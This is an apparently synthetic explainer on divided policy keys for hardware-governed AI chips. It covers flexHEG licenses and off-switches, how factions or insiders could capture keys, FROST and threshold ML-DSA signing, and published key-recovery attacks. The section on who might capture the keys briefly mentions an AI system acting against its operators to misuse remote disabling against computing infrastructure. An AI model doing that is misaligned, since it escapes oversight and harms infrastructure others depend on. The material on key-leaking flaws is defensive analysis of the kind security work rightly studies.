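# Threshold signing and two-person rules for domestic control of AI chip policy keys

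## What policy keys on AI chips are and why control of them matters

A policy key is a private signing key whose signature makes an AI chip accept a new rule or a renewed permission to run. AI chips are specialised processors, mostly in large data centers, that companies use to train and run AI models. Several researchers have proposed building these chips to enforce a set of rules on themselves, called a ruleset, which the right signature could change long after the chip is sold. Most of this work is about agreements between states, but the same mechanism would work inside a single country. Whoever held the keys there could restrict or switch off computing that companies, universities and the government itself depend on.

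*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the usual case for regulating AI through its hardware. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. A regulator can keep a physical chip from someone far more easily than an algorithm. Computing power is also easy to measure, and very few firms make the chips. All of this would help a careful regulator, but also a faction that wanted the same control for worse reasons. Designs for AI chips that take their rules from divided policy keys exist on paper, but nobody has publicly shown such a chip in service.

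### How a signature works

A digital signature scheme uses a pair of large numbers called keys. The private key stays secret, and the public key can go to anyone. To sign a message m, the holder of the private key runs m through a hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint H(m), and then computes a signature s = Sign(private key, H(m)). Anyone with the public key can compute Verify(public key, H(m), s), which returns true or false. If someone changes even one character of the message, the fingerprint changes and the check fails. Phone and laptop manufacturers already sign firmware (the low-level code that runs a device), and the device checks the signature before installing it. Today's computers can't forge a signature without the private key. A large quantum computer might be able to do so for the common schemes, so Petrie and Aarne (2025) recommend quantum-resistant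 signatures for chips in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

A valid signature proves only that someone applied the private key to that exact file. The chip cannot check whether that person acted lawfully or willingly, or understood the file.

### One rule change, from draft to chip

The most detailed design is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds the AI chip and an auxiliary chip, the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, where it reads the data and instructions passing through, checks signatures and enforces the ruleset. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secrets on both chips. In the harsher version, the circuit also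 blows microscopic fuses to permanently disable the AI chip.

Suppose a government requires any training run above 10^26 arithmetic operations to halt unless the model has passed a specified safety test. Someone first has to turn that rule into a program, which is harder than it sounds. A chip can count operations, but it cannot observe what people later do with the results. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) doubt that every worthwhile rule can be reduced to something a chip can check by itself. Operation counts and standard tests are among the easier things to check.

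The program then goes to the key holders, the people or institutions that each control an approval key. An approval rule states which combinations of key holders can approve the program. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring signatures from k of the n key holders, with a stricter requirement for replacing the whole system than for adjusting one number within a range fixed in advance. Each key holder who agrees signs the file's fingerprint.

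The update can be delivered by any channel, including a memory stick carried into a data center with no internet connection, because its safety depends on the signatures rather than on how it is delivered.

On arrival the guarantee processor runs a short procedure, for which Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode. It computes the fingerprint of the file and goes through the attached signatures one at a time. It skips any signer who is not on its stored list of public keys, and it skips any signer it has already counted, so that nobody votes twice. It tests each remaining signature against that signer's public key. When the count reaches k it accepts the update, and if the signatures run out first it rejects it. (A threshold signature, in which several key holders jointly produce one ordinary signature, would move this counting off the chip.)

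An owner who dislikes the new rule could still leave the old one in place. The flexHEG design addresses this with operating licenses, which are signed, time-limited permissions. A chip without a current license stops or slows down. Each license can specify a minimum ruleset version, so once the old license expires, the chip needs a new one that works only with the new rule. With three-month licenses, an owner could delay the change for up to three months. After that, the guarantee processor counts the operations used to produce each model, including counts that arrive with data from other chips, and blocks the step that would take an untested model past the limit.

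An update can also change the approvals the chip requires for later updates. In Petrie and Aarne's proposal, a new version can alter the list of accepted signers or the number of signatures required. A group that can meet the approval rule once could therefore remove all other signers from the list.

### Ruleset, license and refusal

Whoever holds the policy keys controls the ruleset and can license particular chips or withhold renewal. The flexHEG reports deal mainly with states, so the domestic examples here are inferences from the reports' designs.

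Changing the ruleset affects every governed chip at once, which makes it harder to target one opponent. Petrie and colleagues see some protection in this, but it looks weak. Aarne and Petrie worry that a bloc of states could throttle a type of chip or model that mainly one rival uses. A domestic faction could do the same to a model that a disfavoured company or an opposition-run regional government relies on. It could also require every chip to report its workloads to a ministry. David Dalrymple, who originated the flexHEG concept, wanted permanent limits on the content of future rulesets to prevent such abuses. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that such limits are most likely infeasible, at least in early versions.

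Licenses allow narrower targeting, because a license can name a single device. Aarne and Petrie describe a scheme in which a government must sign a device-specific license for each chip in its territory, and they say the government would gain substantially more power over individual users and might abuse it. A faction with this power could favor its friends without writing any rule. It could license their data centers and attach conditions to everyone else's licenses, such as handing over a customer's records. It could also permit itself a training run that it denies to everyone else, which over a few years might matter more than any shutdown.

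Refusing to renew a chip's license requires no signature. Petrie and colleagues call this the only reliable form of remote off-switch, because a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a command to stop. The design therefore makes a chip stop when its license expires. How quickly chips stop after a refusal depends on the length of the license. If licenses last ninety days and renewal dates are spread evenly, about a third of the chips would stop within thirty days of a general refusal, and all of them by day ninety. Other designs are much faster. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small locking circuits across each chip, and one of its calculations assumes two licenses a day for each circuit. The permission to run also resets to zero whenever the chip powers on, so a chip that restarted during a refusal would not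 work.

A refusal is also harder to attribute to anyone. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signed license proves its own existence, but proving that a key holder never signed one would probably require evidence from every device that contains the key.

Requiring more key holders to sign makes it harder to abuse the power to impose rules but easier to abuse the power to withhold licenses. If all five of a country's key holders must sign a new rule, a faction that controls one or two of them cannot impose anything. If all five must also sign licenses, any one of them can shut down the country's governed chips by not signing. Under the reverse arrangement, which Aarne and Petrie suggest for licenses among states, a license from any one state is enough, so a device is disabled only if all of them refuse. But then a single friendly key holder can keep a dangerous chip running. In general, if t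 of n holders must sign to grant a license, n - t + 1 refusals are enough to deny it, so each signature added to the requirement reduces the number of refusals needed by one. A country could, and probably should, use different approval rules for rulesets and for licenses, but for each it has to decide which kind of abuse it fears more.

Petrie and colleagues suggest softening the choice with a baseline ruleset that would always allow some small-scale or pre-approved computing, even without a license. They compare it to a bill of rights. But if the baseline turned out to contain a loophole, nobody could reliably force a fix.

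### Who might capture the keys

Capture means that one faction gains the power to issue or withhold valid approvals for its own ends. A faction can capture the system by lawfully appointing enough of the key holders, without stealing any keys, and its signatures will still verify as before.

A head of government could try to control the keys through orders, dismissals and appointments. An agency that holds a key for one purpose, such as stopping chip smuggling, could start using it for another. An insider, perhaps a technician who runs the signing equipment, might slip in an extra file for signing or copy a key. Aarne and Petrie expect the factory to load the key holders' public keys during assembly, so the chip vendor could add its own and create key holders whom nobody had appointed. Vendors already have a related power, because chips that check their firmware at start-up run only code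 signed by the manufacturer.

Petrie notes that an outside intruder who stole the private keys could issue unlimited valid licenses, and that one who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. His remedies conflict here too, because backup copies protect against destruction but give a thief more places to look. Sastry and colleagues add that the intruder could be an AI system acting against its operators' wishes, which might use a remote disabling mechanism to attack computing infrastructure.

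### What researchers have proposed so far

Sastry and colleagues briefly discuss dividing this authority within one country. They imagine a "start switch" for the riskiest training runs, with digital votes and vetoes, on chips that begin work only when all the required parties have signed. Those parties might be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. As a precedent, they cite permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. They call the proposal speculative and think that only extreme scenarios might justify it. They warn that it could "concentrate enormous power in the hands of every party" with a veto, and that well-meant vetoes have blocked useful progress elsewhere. They also worry that key holders would need to know what a training run involves before approving it, and those details may be trade secrets.

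Later engineering work has not gone much further on this point. Petrie describes his locking circuits in detail. Each has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about half a percent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. But he leaves who authorizes use outside the scope of his paper. He lists a quorum of independent parties as a defense against key theft, but leaves multi-party approval to future work.

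*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty proposed mechanisms for readiness in April 2026 and placed multiparty control of training runs in the lowest class, "speculative". No prototype exists, and basic questions remain open: how to manage the keys, what happens when a signatory does not answer, who picks the signatories, and how much delay the approvals would add. On remote disabling, Ansari found that researchers had proposed spreading the authority over several independent jurisdictions but had not designed this in detail. Jurisdictions are also an easier case than the branches of one government, because two states have separate police forces and budgets, while a ministry and a court may share both.

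In *Resourced Authority* (August 2026), Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme model a scheme in which the people affected by a deployed AI agent pledge support or opposition, and the result determines how much computing the agent may use. A signed license conveys that decision to the hardware. They write that whoever holds the license-signing key is the governance authority, and that custody of the key is "not an implementation detail". The chip checks only the license, so even if the vote is fair, a key holder could ignore it and sign a license anyway.

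### Location checks, off-switches and US law

Congress has so far focused on locating chips. As introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location verification on export-controlled AI chips before they go abroad. Exporters would have to report chips that turn up in the wrong place or show signs of tampering, and the department would study whether to add further security mechanisms. As of early October 2026, the bill had not become law. It was likely to pass as part of the annual defense bill, and negotiators could still change the text. The 2025 version would not create policy keys or any power to switch off chips inside the United States.

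A location check does not itself stop a chip from working, but one more rule would make it an off-switch. In the method that Ansari rates as closest to use, trusted servers time how long a chip takes to answer a cryptographic challenge. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer shows that the chip is nearby. The added rule would put a chip into a restricted mode if it could not confirm its location. Petrie and colleagues observe that whoever runs the servers could then shut down a particular device by declining to respond to it. A location law that also allowed this restriction would in effect create a license system.

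Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, objects to any such power. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (August 2025), its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips have no kill switches and should not have them. He argued that a built-in control of that kind is a single point of failure that invites attacks by hackers and hostile states and would damage trust in American technology. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in this position, since foreign customers will hesitate to buy a chip that Washington can turn off. The security argument still deserves an answer, and divided keys are a partial one because a thief would need several keys instead of one. They do not protect against a flaw in the circuit that checks the signatures, which an attacker could exploit without any key.

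## How one signature can require several key holders

A chip can check a single threshold signature, for which each key holder has only a share of one private key. In Petrie and Aarne's procedure, the chip instead counts separate signatures from different keys. Threshold signatures build on a method for splitting secrets that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

### Splitting a secret into shares

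Shamir's method encodes the secret as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Someone picks a random slope for a line crossing at that height, then gives each key holder a different point on the line. Any two holders can work out the line and read off the secret, but one holder alone can't, because many lines pass through a single point.

Real schemes do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, which means keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. For an example, 17 is large enough. Suppose the secret is 7, the random slope is 5, and any two of three holders should be able to recover the secret. The line is f(x) = 7 + 5x. Its values at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 12, 17 and 22, so holders 1, 2 and 3 get the remainders 12, 0 and 5 as their shares.

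To recover the secret, two holders multiply their shares by weights and add the results. The weights depend only on the holders' numbers. For holders 1 and 3, they are 3/(3 - 1) = 3/2 and 1/(1 - 3) = -1/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 17 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18, which is 1 modulo 17. The weights are therefore 27 and -9, or 10 and 8 modulo 17. The sum is 10 × 12 + 8 × 5 = 160 = 9 × 17 + 7, so the secret is 7. Holders 1 and 2 would use the weights 2 and 16 and would also get 7.

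One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. Holder 1 knows that the secret plus the slope equals 12. A secret of 0 would mean a slope of 12, a secret of 1 would mean a slope of 11, and so on through all 17 possibilities. Each possible secret fits exactly one slope, and the slope was random, so holder 1 can't rule out or favor any of them, even with a faster computer.

A higher threshold replaces the line with a curve that has more random coefficients. A 3-of-5 split uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a t-of-n split uses a polynomial of degree t - 1. With only t - 1 shares, every secret remains equally likely. Ed25519, a common signature scheme, uses a 76-digit prime instead of 17.

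### Why the key should stay in pieces

The obvious way to sign with a split key is to bring enough shares to one machine, rebuild the key, sign the file and erase everything. During each signing, however, that machine briefly holds the whole key, and malicious software on it or a technician with access to its memory could copy it. Whoever had the copy could then sign any ruleset or license without the key holders' approval. The key holders could not detect the theft by examining the original key, because copying leaves no mark on it.

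A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and signs with it without revealing it, which makes the key harder to copy. It can also refuse to sign until enough people have approved, but the complete key is still in one place. Porechna (2026), in *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization*, classifies such a device as a possible lone signer, because anyone who breaks its protection can sign without the approvals. Threshold signatures avoid this by never assembling the key.

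### A threshold signature step by step

Schnorr signatures, which include Ed25519, are easy to split among several key holders because their formula uses only addition and multiplication. Let B be a fixed public point on an elliptic curve. A computer can quickly compute s·B, which is B added to itself s times, even when s has 76 digits, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from s·B on today's machines. The private key is s and the public key is PK = s·B.

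To sign a message m, a single signer picks a random number r, called a nonce, and computes R = r·B. The nonce is used for this signature only. The signer hashes R, PK and m together to get a number c, called the challenge, then computes z = r + c·s and publishes the signature (R, z). The verifier recomputes c and checks that z·B = R + c·PK. With the key 7, a nonce of 13 and a challenge of 2, z = 13 + 2·7 = 27, which is 10 modulo 17.

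FROST lets several key holders jointly compute a single signature. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specify it in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, published as RFC 9591. The RFC series defines many internet protocols, but this document is informational and not an official standard.

The holders first need shares. A trusted dealer could create the key, split it and delete it, but a dealer who secretly kept a copy could sign alone for as long as the key lasted. Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Connolly and colleagues leave its details out of their specification. In a common version, every holder acts as dealer for a random line of their own. Suppose the three lines are 3 + 2x, 10 + 9x and 11 + 11x, with all arithmetic modulo 17. Each holder privately sends every other holder the value of their line at that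 holder's number, then adds the values they receive to the value of their own line at their own number. Holder 1 adds 5, 2 and 5 and gets 12. The three lines sum to 24 + 22x, which reduces to 7 + 5x, so the holders end up with the same shares as before, but nobody has chosen or seen the key, 7.

A dishonest holder might send someone a point that isn't on the line. To prevent this, each holder publishes their line's coefficients multiplied by B, which lets others test a point without learning the line. For the combined line, holder 3 would check that 5·B equals 7·B + 3·(5·B), which is 22·B. The two are equal because multiples of B repeat every 17 steps in this small example. The technique comes from Paul Feldman (1987). Holders usually must also prove that they know their own secret coefficient, so that nobody can choose one that cancels out the others'.

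Signing then takes two rounds, usually run by a coordinator who needs no secret information:

1. Each participating holder i picks two secret nonces, d_i and e_i, and sends the coordinator the points D_i = d_i·B and E_i = e_i·B. These are the nonce commitments.
2. The coordinator sends every participant the message and the full list of commitments. Each holder hashes these with the public key and their own number to get a binding factor b_i. They compute R as the sum of all the D_i + b_i·E_i, and then the challenge c. Each returns a partial signature z_i = d_i + b_i·e_i + c·w_i·s_i, where s_i is their share and w_i is their Shamir weight, and deletes the nonces.
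3. The coordinator adds the partial signatures to get z and publishes (R, z).

The binding factor ties each holder's nonces to one message and one group of signers. Some earlier schemes lacked a binding factor, which allowed an attacker to forge signatures.

Suppose holders 1 and 3 sign, the challenge is 2, and their nonces, combined with the binding factors, are 4 and 9. Holder 1's weighted share is 10 × 12 = 120, which is 1 modulo 17, so the partial signature is 4 + 2 × 1 = 6. Holder 3's weighted share is 8 × 5 = 40, which is 6 modulo 17, so the partial signature is 9 + 2 × 6 = 21, which is 4 modulo 17. The coordinator adds 6 and 4 to get 10, the same z that a single signer with the whole key produced above. The weighted shares 1 and 6 add up to the key, but neither holder sends theirs without adding a random nonce.

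The verifier makes one check, z·B = R + c·PK, exactly as for a single signer. In the example it compares 10·B with 13·B + 2·(7·B) = 27·B, and they match. A chip that already accepts Ed25519 signatures would need no new circuitry or code to accept one from five agencies.

Reusing a nonce for a different challenge exposes the holder's share. If holder 1 answered a second challenge of 5 with the same combined nonce, the answer would be 4 + 5 × 1 = 9. Anyone who saw both answers could subtract 6 from 9, divide by the difference between the challenges, and get the weighted share, 1. They could then calculate the share itself, 12.

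FROST also cannot finish a signing session if a participant drops out or sends an invalid partial signature. The remaining holders have to start again with someone else. The coordinator can identify a holder who sends an invalid partial signature by checking it against that holder's public share, but the protocol does not identify one who stays silent. Connolly and colleagues recommend that participants check what they are signing, since otherwise whoever supplies the messages could get a signature on anything. For a policy key, each institution therefore needs a way to read a ruleset independently of the coordinator's description of it.

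### One joint signature or several separate ones

Threshold signatures are already in commercial use. Porechna, of the company EternaX Labs, cites Fireblocks and BitGo, two firms that safeguard cryptocurrency and use threshold signatures for customers' transactions. The method is useful there because a blockchain such as Bitcoin expects one ordinary signature, and nobody can easily change what it accepts. A guarantee processor would be a new device, so its designers could simply program it to check that enough key holders had signed separately.

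With a threshold signature the chip stores one public key, while with separate signatures it stores every key holder's public key and the approval rule. The extra keys take little memory even with ML-DSA, a standard quantum-resistant scheme with much larger keys than Ed25519. *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* (2026) lists 1,312 bytes for a public key and 2,420 for a signature in the smallest version of ML-DSA. A 3-of-5 rule would therefore need 6,560 bytes of stored keys and 7,260 bytes of signatures per update. Even five signatures in the largest version, at the 4,627 bytes each listed in *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026), total about 23 kilobytes, which hardly matters for an update to a data center chip. The extra storage might matter for Petrie's tiny locking circuits, which have little room for a list of keys.

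A bigger difference is that separate signatures show which holders approved a ruleset, and anyone with the public keys can confirm this years later. A FROST signature looks the same whichever holders took part, and doesn't even show that there was more than one. If a court later asked who had approved an unlawful rule, the answer would depend on the coordinator's logs, which the coordinator could have altered. Some vendors are working on this. *Introducing Pebble* (Lapiha, 2026) announces an extension from Silence Laboratories that binds the identity of the signing group to a standard ML-DSA signature without changing its format.

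Replacing a key holder is easier with a threshold signature than with separate signatures, perhaps too easy. The current holders can issue new shares of the same key to a new group without changing the public key on the chips, though the old shares remain a danger if their owners keep them. A faction that controlled enough shares could therefore redistribute the key among its allies without the chips or the public detecting any change. With separate signatures, every chip needs a signed update to its list of public keys, which takes longer but leaves evidence.

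Separate signatures also let each holder move to a new signature scheme at their own pace. A threshold scheme has to change for everyone at once, usually with a new key and a new joint protocol. Porechna compares six design families and finds that none has all three of these properties: the output is an ordinary single signature, no component can sign alone, and the group can switch signature schemes without rebuilding its protocol.

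For a new AI chip, separate signatures look like the better default. The chip can count them, and having a public record of approvals easily justifies a few kilobytes of extra data. Threshold signatures make more sense for very small circuits or for existing chips whose signature check nobody can change. The two methods can also be combined. For example, a court could use FROST to split its own key among three judges, while the chip counted the court as one signer.

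### Why quantum-resistant keys are harder to split

A large quantum computer could break FROST by recovering s from s·B. This is a problem for policy keys because a chip may stay in service for years and its signature check may be fixed in hardware. For firmware, *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) describes hash-based signatures as the usual recommendation. These rely only on the difficulty of reversing a hash function. LMS and XMSS are the main examples, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approved both.

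LMS and XMSS build one public key from a tree of many one-time keys. Each signature reveals part of a one-time key's secret, and an attacker who saw two signatures from the same key might combine the revealed parts into a forgery. The signer therefore has to keep a reliable counter so that it never reuses a key. A tree of height h allows 2^h signatures, so a height of 20 gives about a million, more than enough for rulesets. A country that issued individual three-month licenses to a million chips would use up such a tree in about three months, but signers can stack trees to get more signatures.

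Splitting these keys is hard because hashing lacks the arithmetic structure of Schnorr signatures. If two shares add up to a secret, the hash of the secret can't be computed from the hashes of the shares. According to Porechna's summary of a result by Kondi, Kumar and Vanegas, signers with no dealer, no advance preparation and no guaranteed honest majority have to compute the hash function itself jointly, which is possible but very slow. Kelsey, Lang and Lucks found an efficient method for LMS-like schemes, but it requires a trusted dealer and a large shared reference file. PRAWNS, a newer proposal, doesn't yet have a way to generate keys without a dealer. Its security condition is also demanding, since at least four of five holders would have to sign if two might be corrupt.

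None of this affects separate signatures, because each holder can run an ordinary LMS tree with their own counter, and the chip counts the signatures.

ML-DSA looks more promising for threshold signing because it resembles Schnorr. The signer picks a random y, derives a challenge c from y and the message, and uses the secret s to compute z = y + c·s, where y, s and z are lists of numbers that have to stay small. If z is too large, or fails another size test involving a second secret, it could reveal something about the key, so the signer discards it and tries again.

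A lone signer does this privately in about half a millisecond. A group has to decide together whether to discard an attempt, without any member seeing the discarded result. The holders' contributions also tend to add up to a value that is too large. If each of t holders passes their own test with probability p, all of them pass with probability of about p^t, so the number of attempts needed grows quickly with the size of the group.

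### The best threshold ML-DSA schemes so far

Trilithium, published in 2025, worked for only two signers and relied on a trusted party to prepare 234 megabytes of random data. Two schemes presented in 2026 go well beyond it. *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* (Celi, del Pino and colleagues, 2026) gives each holder several small secrets and lets holders test their contributions before revealing them. Its tests used machines in Taipei, Seoul, London and Virginia. *Quorus* (Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues, 2026) instead has the holders run a general protocol for computing on shared data, and moves the computationally heavy hash outside that protocol. Kao and Chang (2026) claim that *TALUS* needs fewer rounds than either because it does part of the testing before the message arrives.

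| Scheme | Signers | Rounds of messages | Reported cost | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celi and colleagues | Up to 6 | 3 per attempt, about 2 attempts | 0.5–18 ms per attempt on a local network, 27–751 ms over long distances | Fewer than t holders are corrupt |
| Bienstock and colleagues | Any number | 16–29 or 23–79, depending on who counts | From 150 kB per holder per attempt | More than half of the holders are honest |
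| Kao and Chang | Any number | 2, or 1 with a trusted enclave | A few ms of computing plus network delay | More than half are honest, or the enclave is secure; about 16,000 signatures per key |

Each design produces an ordinary ML-DSA signature that an unmodified chip would accept. The design by Celi and colleagues is limited to six holders because of the amount of data they must exchange. With seven holders, each could need up to 6 megabytes per attempt, and with eight, about 70 megabytes. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) reports signing with up to 32 holders in 4 to 194 milliseconds. However, its fastest figures, like Kao and Chang's single round, depend on a trusted enclave, a protected area inside a processor, which again gives an attacker a single point to break.

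Signing speed is unlikely to matter for rulesets, which officials would debate for days or weeks, but it could matter for licenses. If each device license took two attempts of 751 milliseconds, signing a million of them one after another would take over two weeks, though the holders could run many sessions in parallel.

The need for an honest majority is a more serious limit on the approval rule. In Kao and Chang's version without an enclave, n must be at least 2t - 1, where n is the number of key holders and t is the number who must sign. Five key holders could therefore use a 3-of-5 rule but not a 4-of-5 rule. To require four of five signatures for its most drastic updates, a country would have to use the scheme by Celi and colleagues or count separate signatures.

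No official standard settles these choices yet. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited researchers to submit designs for public study. Teams had to present a preview before submitting a full package, and NIST scheduled the last of three rounds of preview talks for September 30 to October 13, 2026. NIST lists 60 preview papers, including FROST, the three threshold ML-DSA schemes in the table, and two hash-based entries, Haystack and TALH. Full packages must contain a specification, open-source code, test results and notes on patents. NIST planned to confirm the deadlines after the last talks.

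The process may not produce a standard even then. Brandão and Peralta say public analysis will lead to a report on the submitted schemes, which may include recommendations for future processes. A chip designer who needs a quantum-resistant threshold signature soon would have to pick one before the review ends.

### Flaws that leak keys

An attack on TALUS published in July 2026 shows why that would be risky. *Key-Recovery Attacks on TALUS* (Niot, 2026) showed that anyone who watched key generation in the enclave-free version of TALUS could recover every holder's share. The scheme published values meant to let holders check each other, much like the coefficients multiplied by B in the Schnorr case, but in ML-DSA simple algebra reverses the operation that produces them. Niot co-authored the competing scheme by Celi and colleagues, but anyone can check the algebra.

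In August, *A Key-Recovery Attack on TALUS-MPC in TALUS v4* (Jo, 2026) described another attack. The attacker controls the coordinator and t - 1 holders, one fewer than the scheme was supposed to require. The attacker runs two signing sessions with the same nonce, each with a different honest holder. Each honest holder takes part once and has no reason to suspect anything. Subtracting one result from the other cancels the nonce and reveals the key, for the same reason as in the Schnorr example above.

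Kao and Chang have since revised their paper to discuss Niot's work. They now require a new key after about 16,000 signatures, because each signature leaks a little information. For policy keys, that would mean regularly sending a new public key to every chip.

Published software for threshold ECDSA, an older scheme that is the split version of the signature Bitcoin originally used, has also contained flaws that leaked private keys. Even unsplit ML-DSA is easy to implement incorrectly. According to *Bernstein Demonstrates ML-DSA Key Recovery in Under One Second* (2026), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein published attacks that exploit two kinds of software bug to recover a working key on a laptop. He estimates that a quarter of ML-DSA software libraries will have severe vulnerabilities when first released.

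An audit of a divided policy key would therefore have to cover much more than whether the final signature verifies, because the chip would also accept signatures made with a leaked key. The auditors would need to examine key generation, everything the holders send each other, and what happens to nonces when a session fails or restarts. They would also have to test the system with dishonest participants, because in Jo's attack each honest holder follows the rules. If all the holders run the same program, one bug can expose all their shares, so having at least two independently written versions would help.

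Separate signatures limit this kind of damage because a flaw in one holder's software exposes only that holder's key, and an attacker still needs enough other keys to meet the approval rule. This protection is lost if all the holders use the same faulty library.

### What the mathematics proves and what it assumes

Shamir's method is provably secure however much computing power an attacker has, because with fewer than t shares every possible secret remains equally likely. FROST's guarantee is slightly weaker because the public key is known, and a powerful enough computer could derive the private key from it. As long as nobody can do that, an attacker who controls the coordinator and t - 1 holders cannot forge a signature. The proof also depends on the hash function behaving like a random one and the software following the protocol.

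Many of these proofs assume that the attacker chooses whom to corrupt before the protocol starts. A political faction would more likely wait to see who resists and then pressure whoever seems weakest. Celi and colleagues argue that choosing targets during the protocol makes little difference to their scheme's security when there are six or fewer holders, while Kao and Chang leave the question open for their scheme.

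No proof gives the probability that t holders will fall under the same control, which depends on how independent they are. Under a 3-of-5 rule, if each holder independently has a 5 percent chance of being compromised in a given year, the probability that at least three are compromised in the same year is about 0.12 percent. If one minister can dismiss and replace three of the five, that probability is at least as high as the probability that the minister decides to do so. The same applies if three holders keep their shares on equipment that one contractor maintains.

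## What the chip checks before it accepts a new rule

Before accepting a new ruleset, the guarantee processor must check that enough listed signers have signed it, that it is not older than the one the chip already runs, that it has not expired and that it is meant for this chip. If the processor only counted valid signatures, it would accept any ruleset that enough key holders had ever signed, including one they abandoned years ago because it had a loophole. Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode includes the signature count, and their wider design includes version numbers and time limits. The check on target devices is an inference from the device-specific licenses in the flexHEG reports.

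### What each check prevents

An update file can carry public keys along with its signatures. If the chip trusted those keys, anyone could make five key pairs and approve their own ruleset, so the chip needs its own record of the valid keys. Petrie would wire the public keys into the circuit, because somebody could misconfigure keys written after manufacture, by accident or on purpose. But nobody can replace a wired-in key, so a stolen private key would work for as long as the chip does. He suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage.

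The chip needs an approval rule so that one key holder can't act alone. The number of signatures required must depend on the type of update, and the chip must determine that type itself. Suppose two signatures are enough to adjust a number and four are needed to replace the whole program. If the chip relied on the file's label, two key holders could replace the program by labeling the update an adjustment. A safer chip would accept two-signature updates only in a fixed format that can't contain a program.

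The version number prevents rollback, which means reinstalling an old file whose signatures still verify. An owner might do this to regain a loophole, or a thief to restore a key list that includes a stolen key. The chip stores the highest version it has accepted and refuses anything lower. It usually records this number in fuses, which it can burn but never restore. Caliptra, the open-source security design described below, sets aside 128 bits of fuses for the number. If every new version burned one fuse, 128 fuses would be plenty for monthly rules. But in the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) asked for rules that could change perhaps every ten minutes, which would use up the fuses in less than a day. Such frequent updates would need a protected counter that the chip can rewrite.

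Expiry dates stop people from saving signed files and loading them much later. Three key holders might sign a harsh emergency ruleset during a crisis and never use it. Without an expiry date, someone who had kept the file could load it two years later on any chip with a lower version number, even if all three signers had left office. Aarne and Petrie suggest that early versions might last only a month, so that everyone has to install fixes quickly, and that later versions might last longer once the software is stable.

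The chip checks that it is on the ruleset's list of target devices, which keeps an exemption from spreading to other chips. Without this check, a lenient ruleset that the key holders approved for 200 chips in a test laboratory would also work on 20,000 chips in a data center. Petrie's locking circuits solve this problem for licenses. Each circuit sends out a fresh random number and accepts only a license issued for that number.

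### Caliptra and its two signers

Chip companies can build Caliptra into data center processors, including graphics chips, to check firmware when the chip starts. It already requires two parties to sign. Caliptra does not involve policy keys, but much of the checking is the same. CHIPS Alliance, the open-source hardware group that maintains it, released version 1.0 in March 2024 and version 2.0 in July 2025.

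Under the main specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, both the chip's vendor and its owner must sign the firmware. The vendor vouches that the code is genuine, and the owner makes sure that only updates it has authorized go onto its machines. The checking code sits in read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture. In the specification for that code, CHIPS Alliance sets out roughly these steps:

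1. The chip computes the fingerprint of the vendor key list that came with the firmware and compares it with a fingerprint in its fuses.
2. It confirms that the vendor key in use is on the list and that no fuse marks it as revoked.
3. It compares the owner's keys with a second stored fingerprint.
4. It verifies the signatures on a short header. The vendor and the owner each sign twice, once with an elliptic-curve key and once with a quantum-resistant one, and all four signatures must pass.
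5. The header contains the fingerprint of a table of contents, which contains the fingerprint of each program. The chip checks them all, along with the version number.

If an update fails while the chip is running, the chip goes on using the old firmware.

The owner's signature offers less protection when the optional fuses for the owner's fingerprint are not used. Caliptra then takes the owner's public key from the firmware file at each full restart, so whoever supplies the file can include their own key. They still need the vendor's signature. Caliptra also reports which owner key it used, so an outsider can discover the switch afterwards. A policy chip that accepted any key in place of one key holder's would in practice need one key holder fewer than its approval rule required.

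Caliptra also has a fuse that turns rollback protection off. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, manufacturers should set it only on chips for development or manufacturing. A faction that got such chips into ordinary data centers could go back to old rules at any time. The chip includes the fuse's state in the measurements it reports, so an inspector who asks for them would see that the fuse is set.

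The signed header has no expiry date for the firmware and no list of target devices. A policy chip would have to add both.

### Who can change the list of keys

All these checks compare the file with something stored in the chip, so an abuser who can change what is stored there doesn't need the key holders.

The code that counts the signatures is firmware, and other firmware loads it. If three of five key holders must approve a ruleset but the vendor alone can sign the underlying firmware, the vendor could replace the counting code and bypass the key holders. Every layer that anyone can update therefore needs an approval rule at least as strict as the one for rulesets. Any layer without such a rule has to be in read-only memory, where nobody can fix bugs.

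Dalrymple is optimistic that programmers can write software with no exploitable flaws, and cites HACMS, a US defense research project that ran from 2013 to 2017, as proof. He is less sure about protecting the hardware from physical attack. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers on each device and following the majority, so that a back door in one vendor's processor would not be enough to control the result.

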